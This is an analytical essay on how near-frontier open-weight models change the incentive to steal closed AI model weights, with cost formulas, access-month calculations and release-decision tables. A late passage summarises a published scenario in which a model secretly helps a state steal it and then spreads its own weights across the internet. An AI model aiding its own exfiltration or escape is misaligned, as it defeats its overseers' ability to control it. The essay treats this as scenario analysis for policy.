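If an open model can do most of what a stolen one can, the theft is worth only the difference between them. Banerjee makes this point about sales to other states, but it also applies to private use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists closed models' greater average capability as one reason they attract thieves, so narrowing the gap should reduce the incentive to steal them.

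Let *L* be the closed model's lead over the best free one, in months, and *d* the months a thief needs to take the model and get it running. Let *v* be what each month with a better model is worth to the thief, and *F* the fixed cost of the operation. If the theft succeeds, the thief's net gain is

*v* × (*L* − *d*) − *F*

As an illustration, suppose that each month is worth $10 million and the operation costs $50 million.

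| | 12-month lead | 3-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the lead | $120 million | $30 million |
| Net gain if the thief can use the model at once | $70 million | −$20 million |
| Net gain if it takes two months to get the model running | $50 million | −$40 million |

A near-frontier release that cuts the lead from twelve months to three therefore turns a profitable theft into a loss. Delay makes the difference larger, because two months of preparation use up a sixth of a twelve-month lead but two-thirds of a three-month lead.

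The result depends heavily on *v*, the value the thief places on each month of lead. With no delay, the thief breaks even at about $4.2 million a month for the longer lead and $16.7 million for the shorter one. The release deters only thieves whose valuation lies between those figures. A state that values each month at $100 million would still net $250 million from a three-month lead.

Better security and a shorter lead over open models reinforce each other in discouraging theft. If an operation costs $10 million, RAND's ceiling for a routine state operation, stealing a model with a three-month lead is worthwhile for anyone who values that lead at more than about $3.3 million a month. If it costs $1 billion, the ceiling for a top-priority operation, the lead must be worth more than about $333 million a month, and even a rich government might hesitate.

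*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) values stolen weights by the training cost they save. It considers a future in which developers stop increasing the computing power used for training and use 100 times as much to answer requests. Better methods and chips cut the cost of training a model of a given quality about fourfold a year, so a model that costs $400 million to reproduce now would cost $100 million next year. The thief would also have to pay for the computing behind each answer, which at a large scale would cost much more than the training, so a state with few chips would gain little from the weights alone.

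### Which free model counts

How much an open model reduces the incentive to steal a closed one depends on how far it trails the closed model at the task the thief has in mind. In June, Uren (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had closed the gap in hacking ability. A month later, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 had scored 32.2 per cent overall in the joint British and American tests, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. K3 might replace a stolen model for someone writing ordinary software, but a military hacking unit would still have had good reason to want an American one.

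How much an open model reduces the incentive to spy also depends on who built it. Instead of stealing an American model, the Chinese government can use the best model in China, whether or not its developer publishes it. Kimi K3 presumably reduced China's need for stolen weights as much in the eleven days before its weights were published as afterwards. Publication makes more difference to states that can't build such a model, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

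An American release would weaken China's motive to spy only if the model was better than China's own models. In early December 2026, the best American open-weight model was almost three months further behind the frontier than Moonshot's, so American releases were probably doing little to discourage Chinese spying.

### Why a short lead may still be worth stealing

The worked example treats theft as a single event, but an intruder who stays inside a company's systems can take one model after another. If the $50 million operation yields four models in succession, each three months ahead of any freely available model, the thief gets 12 months of advantage for one fixed cost. The gain is $70 million, the same as from a single model with a 12-month lead. Frequent open releases would hardly deter such a thief.

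Standing access also helps with timing, because a spy who is already inside can wait for a model worth taking. A routine state operation may take a year, and a lead can shrink considerably before it finishes. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities, and ten weeks later Moonshot launched a model that rivalled the best American ones on key general benchmarks.

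**AI that speeds up research.** The strongest objection concerns models that help build their successors. Banerjee imagines a thief stealing an unreleased model that makes AI research five times faster. If the thief has it for *L* months and it multiplies the speed of research by *m*, the extra progress is

*L* × (*m* − 1)

A three-month lead with a model that makes research five times as fast gives 12 months of extra research, while a 12-month lead with a model that makes it 1.5 times as fast gives only six. The shorter lead is therefore worth twice as much, and the thief might use it to overtake the developer.

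A good free model still reduces this gain. If the free model alone made research three times faster, the stolen model would add only six months in the first case. The thief also needs chips for experiments, however fast the ideas come. The objection applies only to thieves with serious AI programmes of their own, so it gives no reason to expect more theft by ordinary criminals.

Open near-frontier models may explain why people disagree so much about the stakes of weight theft. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that stolen weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That estimate seems too high when open models trail the frontier by three to eight months, unless the stolen model speeds up the thief's own research or the developer has kept a much better model unreleased.

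A laboratory with a strong model and experienced engineers can put a stolen training method to use quickly. Open releases give more laboratories that starting point, especially when the developer also publishes a technical report and training software, as with Kimi K3. Open releases can therefore make stolen training methods more valuable, even though they make stolen weights less valuable.

In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) compared the information that East German informants in the West supplied from 1970 to 1989 with changes in each sector's productivity, meaning its output for a given amount of labour and equipment. They estimate that, without the spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The returns came mainly from relatively few high-quality pieces of information,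 and were particularly large in sectors already closer to West Germany's technological frontier.

A simple version of the substitution argument would lead us to expect the opposite, since those sectors had less catching up to do. One explanation is that they had the skills to use the stolen information. But the study measures the value of that information, not how governments chose their targets, and East German factories had no free product comparable to an open-weight model. The study is good evidence that being close to the frontier can make espionage worthwhile, but weaker evidence about the effect of publishing weights.

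Cheaper alternatives to launched models may lead spies to target things that have no free equivalent. The Cipher Brief argued after DeepSeek's success that the real danger was theft of unreleased internal models. If a laboratory uses a model internally for three months before launching it with a three-month lead, a thief who takes it as soon as training ends has a six-month lead. The Cipher Brief added that Chinese companies could distil a stolen internal model into smaller, cheaper ones, which would partly make up for their shortage of advanced chips.

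Algorithmic secrets are another obvious target, because one person can remember them. The weights of an open model don't reveal a rival's newest methods, so there is still a reason to steal them. Dean thought in April 2025 that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get important secrets, and at that price even a small advantage would be worth stealing.

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), people played governments and companies in simulated AI races. The paper reports that stealing weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common actions in all the games, and that it often surprised the other players late in the game. But players didn't risk prison or a real diplomatic crisis, and the games didn't test whether a good free model would have changed their choices.

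The substitution argument therefore works best for launched models and for thieves with limited means. It is much less convincing for a leading state, which can benefit from a short lead and look for models that nobody outside the laboratory has seen.

### Whether close rivals make developers careless

Open-weight rivals could also affect theft by changing how much developers spend to prevent it. In the forecast behind *AI 2027*, Dean expected American companies to make security less of a priority through 2025 because DeepSeek was close behind them. They would gain more from letting employees work freely with the weights, and Dean assumed that about 1,000 people at the leading company did so. In 2026, models would start to speed up AI research noticeably, so a lead would grow by itself and become worth guarding again.

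The commercial pressure Dean describes is real. Miles Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025) that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main area of competition. He thought a company could not accept a security measure that slowed its work by half, which would erase a three-month lead in six months. A 5 per cent slowdown would take five years to erase the same lead.

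Brundage also argues that some weights will always be worth protecting, such as those that cost billions of dollars to train or were trained on very sensitive data. He is responding to people who say that guarding weights is pointless because DeepSeek reproduced an American reasoning model cheaply. He wants laboratories to make stealing a model much more expensive than recreating it.

By that standard, a launched model needs less security when an open-weight model is nearly as capable, because a would-be thief can start from the open one instead. Spending less to protect the launched model could be sensible, but it could also expose the unreleased successor, which has no free equivalent, if the same servers and staff handle both.

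Press reports about OpenAI are evidence against Dean's expectation. In July 2025, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relayed a Financial Times story that the company had introduced stricter controls on sensitive information and more staff vetting. OpenAI reportedly sped up these changes after DeepSeek released its R1 model that January. According to Design & Reuse, which quotes the newspaper, a source close to the security team said the episode had made OpenAI "much more rigorous".

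This is one story from anonymous sources about one company. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* notes that the effort had begun the year before, so some of it would have happened anyway. OpenAI also believed that DeepSeek had distilled its models, so it may have been reacting to a suspected theft rather than to a good free competitor. The reports also don't rule out Dean's narrower forecast that leading companies would stay at the second security level until 2026, since a company can vet its staff more carefully and still let many of them handle the weights.

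### Espionage before and after DeepSeek and Kimi K3

If near-frontier releases strongly discouraged spying, reports of attempts might fall after January 2025 and again after July 2026. There is no sign of either fall, but the reports are a poor measure of how much spying took place.

Chinese espionage was already growing before R1. The Cipher Brief cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that China-related hacking rose by 150 per cent in 2024, a figure that covers many industries. The intrusion into OpenAI's messages and Linwei Ding's copying of Google's files also came before R1. Nobody has publicly identified OpenAI's intruder. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage in January 2026, but the judge threw out those counts in August.

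Warnings continued after R1. In late June 2026, witnesses told a House committee that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). On 21 July, five days after Kimi K3's launch, former officials gave the House Intelligence Committee a similar warning. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said that China's main intelligence service would now be "looking at frontier model companies" (Defense One, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights, so nobody at that hearing could have known whether their release would change the incentive to spy.

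Warnings continued in November, when the Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) relayed Wall Street Journal reporting that China was still concentrating its spying on advanced American chips and AI.

The alleged distillation of American models by companies with nearly equal models of their own is some evidence against substitution, but it may not show that those companies would also steal weights, because distillation is much cheaper. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the six companies the American agencies named in September had allegedly been distilling American models since 2024. If a campaign costs $480,000, as in the earlier estimate for 16 million exchanges, a three-month lead has to be worth only $160,000 a month to justify it. The same companies might not think a $50 million break-in worthwhile.

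Over the same period as the releases, American models became more useful, the US government changed its chip controls, and journalists and politicians paid more attention to AI espionage. DeepSeek's success may also have persuaded governments that AI was worth stealing. If open releases cut spying attempts by 30 per cent while the growing value of AI doubled them, the total would still rise by 40 per cent. An observer who saw only that total could conclude that the releases had no effect or made matters worse.

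The influence may also run the other way, since stolen methods or distilled answers could partly explain why open-weight models came so close to the frontier. Nobody can count the thefts that spies decided were no longer worthwhile.

A laboratory with good intrusion records could test whether open models reduce the incentive to steal closed ones. If they do, attempts to reach its launched models should fall after a strong open-weight release, relative to attempts to reach its unreleased models. The laboratory could also compare attempts to steal chip designs, which have no free equivalent near the frontier. No laboratory has published such figures.

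## What theft scenarios imply for a decision to release

A developer can estimate how much sooner a release would give a model to each group that might use it, even without knowing how often spies will try to steal the model. The marginal-risk formula doesn't include timing, so it can't produce this estimate. Counting the months of access each group would gain shows that a theft by one group changes little about what a release gives to the others.

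### Months of extra access

For a given group, such as a particular state or a criminal gang, let *T* be the number of months after the proposed release until the group would have an equally capable model without either this release or theft. The group might build one itself or download one from another developer. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that, by month *t*, the group has stolen this model or obtained it from a thief.

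At any moment before *T*, the release makes a difference only if theft hasn't already supplied the model, which has a probability of 1 − *F*(*t*). Adding up these probabilities over time gives the expected number of months of access that the release adds:

*G* = ∫₀ᵀ (1 − *F*(*t*)) d*t*

If theft is impossible, *F* stays at zero and the group gains all *T* months. If the probability of theft rises evenly to *p* at month *T*, the integral is *T* × (1 − *p*/2), because a theft during the period happens, on average, halfway through it.

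Publishing research does less harm if attackers would have acquired the knowledge anyway, an idea that Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) call "counterfactual possession" in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that nobody else will match the model for 12 months. Over that year, the probability of theft by a capable state rises evenly to 50 per cent, and the probability of theft by a non-state group rises evenly to 5 per cent. In the last column, the monthly risk of theft is the same, but another developer publishes an equal model after four months.

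| Group | Months gained if *T* is 12 | Months gained if *T* is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| State with a 50% chance of theft over a year | 9.0 | 3.7 |
| Non-state group with a 5% chance | 11.7 | 4.0 |
| State that steals the model on the first day | 0 | 0 |
| Non-state group, if the state steals the model on the first day and keeps it | 11.7 | 4.0 |

A state with a 50% chance of stealing the model within a year still gains nine months from the model's release. If the state steals the model on the first day, it gains nothing from the release, but the non-state group's gain doesn't change.

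Fast followers reduce these gains more than theft does. Cutting *T* from 12 months to four reduces the state's gain by 5.3 months and the non-state group's by 7.7, while the risk of theft over 12 months reduces them by only 3 and 0.3 months. The prospect of an equal model that is free to download is therefore a stronger argument for publishing than the prospect of theft.

Even if a model's weights were certain to leak, releasing them could still give everyone access much sooner. For example, if the weights were sure to become public within a year, with the date equally likely to fall in any month, releasing them on the first day would give everyone six extra months of access on average.

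Assuming that the chance of theft rises evenly favours the defender, because an intruder can take a model before its launch. If the state's whole 50 per cent chance of theft falls before the release date, the state gains six months from the release instead of nine.

### Choosing *T*

For people who can only download models, *T* is the capability gap, which has recently been three to eight months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that the gap it measured in hacking doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. *T* may therefore be longer for the most worrying abilities.

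For the Chinese government, *T* lasts until a Chinese company matches the model, whether or not the company publishes its weights. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. Groups that have to train their own models wait different lengths of time. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), cheaper training brings an ability first to the largest investors, then to those with moderate budgets, and eventually to individuals. By then the largest investors have much better models.

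Shevlane and Dafoe object to one way of arriving at a short *T*. They think researchers deciding whether to publish should ignore the chance that somebody else will publish the same thing, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Suppose five developers finish equal models a month apart and all plan to publish, while nobody else will match them for a year. The first developer calculates that its release gives the public access only one month earlier. If all five withheld their weights, the public would wait the full 12 months.

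The objection is strongest when the developers could coordinate or answer to the same regulator. It is weaker if the next model will come from a foreign company that will publish it regardless of what American developers do.

### Four kinds of theft

The next table shows how many months of access a release on the proposed date would have added if a thief took the weights two months after that date. It excludes every other chance of theft.

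| What happens | The state's gain | Everyone else's gain if *T* is 12 | Everyone else's gain if *T* is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state steals the weights and keeps them | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| A criminal or insider publishes them at once | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A state steals them and publishes them six months later | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| A state steals them, keeps them, and nobody notices | 2 | 12 | 4 |

**The state keeps the weights.** *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three colleagues, describes such a theft. In mid-2026, Chinese intelligence believes it can steal weights from OpenBrain, a fictional American company, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. China's leaders must decide whether to take the current model or wait for a better one.

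They wait until February 2027 and steal Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. An AI monitoring system spots the transfer and OpenBrain tells the White House, which adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails.

A thief with only one good chance will save it for a valuable model. *F* may therefore be highest for the models whose release is most contentious, in which case an average across all models would understate *F* for those models.

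OpenBrain decides in January not to release Agent-2. If it had published the weights then, China would have had them about a month sooner. Other American companies don't launch nearly comparable models until July, and the scenario doesn't mention anyone publishing those weights, so Russia, criminal groups and everyone else would have gained roughly six months or more.

In a later online discussion, one reader called it naive to expect China to steal weights only once or twice. One of the scenario's writers replied that a second theft was very plausible and that whether to include it had been a toss-up. They settled on one theft because OpenBrain and the government could quickly make another slower and harder, and China, by then only two or three months behind, had less to gain from it. In the scenario, OpenBrain closes many of its data centres' fastest internet connections, so that copying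 the next model, which is about 10 terabytes, would take more than three months.

Another participant had become less confident in such limits since commenting on a draft, because developers were getting more out of smaller models and compression was improving. The participant thought China would probably steal again. If it stole every new model as soon as training ended, releasing a model would give it nothing it didn't already have, and the argument that withholding models can't keep them from China would be correct.

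Even if China repeatedly stole model weights, other groups would gain just as much from a release. In the scenario, outside testers find in July 2027 that a newer model, Agent-3-mini, could help amateurs design a biological weapon. The government believes that terrorists might be able to destroy civilisation if they had its weights. China's possession of Agent-2 is therefore no reason to release Agent-3-mini's weights where terrorists could get them.

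**If a criminal or insider publishes the weights**, *F* rises to 1 for everyone who can download them. A later release by the developer would give attackers almost no additional access and would mainly help honest users who had avoided the stolen file.

The developer should first check what has leaked. If the copy is old, incomplete or badly compressed, releasing the model would still give attackers something new. A criminal who sells the weights privately raises *F* only for the buyers, so the developer shouldn't treat a private sale as a public leak.

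**The state later releases them.** Everyone else's gain then lasts until the state publishes or until *T*, whichever comes first. In the table, publication in month 8 shortens a 12-month gain by four months but does not affect a four-month gain, because in that case the public already has an equal model by month 8.

The kind of release matters too. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a 2026 variation on the same story, the Chinese company fine-tunes the stolen Agent-2 for release as Deep-1. The scenario doesn't specify whether customers would receive the weights or use Deep-1 only through an interface, which would leave the company in control.

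**Nobody notices the theft.** The effect on access is the same as in the first case, but the developer now overestimates what a release would give the thief. Suppose it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the state already has the model. In the 12-month example, it should lower its estimate of the state's gain from 9 months to

0.7 × 9 = 6.3 months

The estimate for the non-state group stays at 11.7. A developer mainly worried about criminals can therefore decide on release without knowing whether a state has broken in.

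An undetected theft may do more damage to other decisions. In the AI Futures Project scenario, China later steals a much stronger model, Agent-4, with secret help from the model. American officials shut down their own copies because they think the model may have dangerous goals. They then discover that China has moved ahead but don't know why. About a month after the theft, Agent-4 spreads its own weights across the internet, so the undetected theft ends in a public leak.

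A company may also learn about a theft in stages. After a breach at a cloud supplier, intruders got into a development machine at Fireworks AI, an American AI company. Fireworks first told customers that it had detected no unauthorised access to their models or data sets. On 10 November 2026, it confirmed that the intruders had accessed some customers' data sets and incomplete model weights, according to *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). A customer that relied on the first notice could have wrongly believed its weights were safe.

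### What the formula leaves out

**Defenders and allies** also gain months of access from a release. They won't steal the model, so their *F* is close to zero unless it leaks. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model can delay defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop. Commey gives each group a single rate of obtaining a substitute, without separating theft from other routes. With the baseline's illustrative values, sophisticated attackers wait an average of 1.05 years and defenders 1.43 years.

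At those rates, a release would add 7.7 months of access for the attackers and 8.6 months for the defenders over the first 12 months. But an opportunistic attacker with no other way to get such a model would gain the full 12 months.

Interface access can reduce what defenders lose when a model's weights are kept closed, but it doesn't always work. In July, for example, closed models refused to analyse Hugging Face's attack records. James (2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*.

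A developer could also give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. Let *μ* be the yearly rate at which they put protection in place, *λ* the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *τ* the length of the head start in years. Commey calculates the chance that protection comes first as

*μ* ÷ (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

With Commey's baseline rates of 2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for attackers, a four-month head start succeeds about 50 per cent of the time and a year's head start about 70 per cent. If a state steals the model on the first day, defenders have no head start over that state, but they still have one over attackers who must wait for the release.

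The formula also counts a month of access as equally dangerous in anyone's hands, although groups vary greatly in their **capacity for harm**. Shevlane and Dafoe expected publication to give the most help to groups in a "Goldilocks zone", which can apply new knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. For model weights, these are groups that can run a model but can't steal or build one. An amateur without the hardware to run a model may gain 11.7 months of access to the weights but hardly be able to use them.

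Scott Alexander offers a reason on Astral Codex Ten to worry less about non-state groups. He notes that the median non-state attack in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents killed nobody. He expects AI to make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective, and thinks the first small disasters would push governments to act. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that the warning might not come in time. A ban after the warning also couldn't recall weights that were already public.

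The risk of **concentrated power** counts in favour of release. A long *T* keeps dangerous abilities away from most people, but it also leaves the best model with one company and perhaps one thief. AI 2027 warns in its summary that a small group in control of superintelligent AI could seize total power. Publishing weights would do less to prevent this than it might seem, because computing power would remain concentrated. In the scenario, China's AI project advances at only half OpenBrain's pace six months after China steals Agent-2, mainly because it has fewer chips.

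### When a confirmed theft should change the decision

Multiplying each group's months of access by the harm it would do per month gives an estimate of harm to compare with the benefits of a release. The table uses the 12-month example and invented units of harm. Suppose honest users would gain 50 units of benefit from a release over the same period.

| Harm per month of access | Added harm before any theft | Added harm if the state has stolen the model on the first day |
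|---|---|---|
| State 10, non-state group 2 | 113 | 23 |
| State 2, non-state group 10 | 135 | 117 |

In the first row, releasing the weights becomes the better choice after the theft, because the added harm falls from well above 50 to well below it. In the second, withholding them is still better. A confirmed theft by a state should therefore change the minds of people who wanted to withhold the model mainly to keep it from that state, if they think the remaining harm is smaller than the benefits.

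Shortening *T* to four months doesn't change either decision in this example, because honest users would also get an equal model sooner. The benefits of release fall from 50 to about 17, while the added harm before a theft falls to 45 in the first row and 47 in the second. Fast followers reduce both the benefits and the added harm, so they favour release only if the benefits last longer than the added harm, for instance because early users build lasting defences.

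| | Favours release | Favours closure |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of harm | A state that already has the model | Groups that can neither steal nor build one |
| What the thief does | Publishes the complete weights | Keeps them secret |
| Defenders | Need their own copy | Can use the closed model, or can't act in time even with their own copy |
| Worst plausible harm | Limited and repairable | Catastrophic or permanent |
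| Power | Control by a few companies is the greater danger | Misuse by many people is the greater danger |

Commey's simulations suggest that the choice of release policy depends more on opportunistic misuse, meaning harm by people who could get the model only if it were published, than on how quickly sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute. In the main set of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, controlled access was the best policy in 25 per cent of cases with the slowest sophisticated attackers and 13 per cent of those with the fastest. It was best in 2.5 per cent of cases with the least opportunistic misuse and 38 per cent of those with the most. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges of values Commey chose.

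Commey also considers a state that already has an adequate substitute, through theft or otherwise. Releasing the model with safeguards is then better if

benefits + harm prevented by defenders − added misuse > discount rate × permanent cost

The first three quantities are yearly, while the permanent cost is a one-time loss from being unable to recall the weights. At Commey's discount rate of 35 per cent, a permanent cost of 100 counts as 35 a year. The theft removes the state's extra capability from the comparison, but not the harm from other users or the permanent cost.

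Before using a theft as a reason to publish, a developer would need to know who has the weights, whether the copy is complete and which version it is. Waiting delays the benefits of a release by a few weeks, but a release based on a mistaken report can't be undone. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that openness should depend on demonstrated safety, and a theft provides no evidence that a model is safe for everyone else to have. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing and outside audits for open-weight releases that are more capable than the leading closed models, as a stolen unreleased model might well be.

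A developer could announce in advance that it will publish any model that a state steals. This would deny the state an exclusive advantage over other countries and might discourage some thefts. But it would also give an insider who wants the weights public a reason to help a foreign spy, and the developer itself would be giving everyone access to a model that only one state had stolen.
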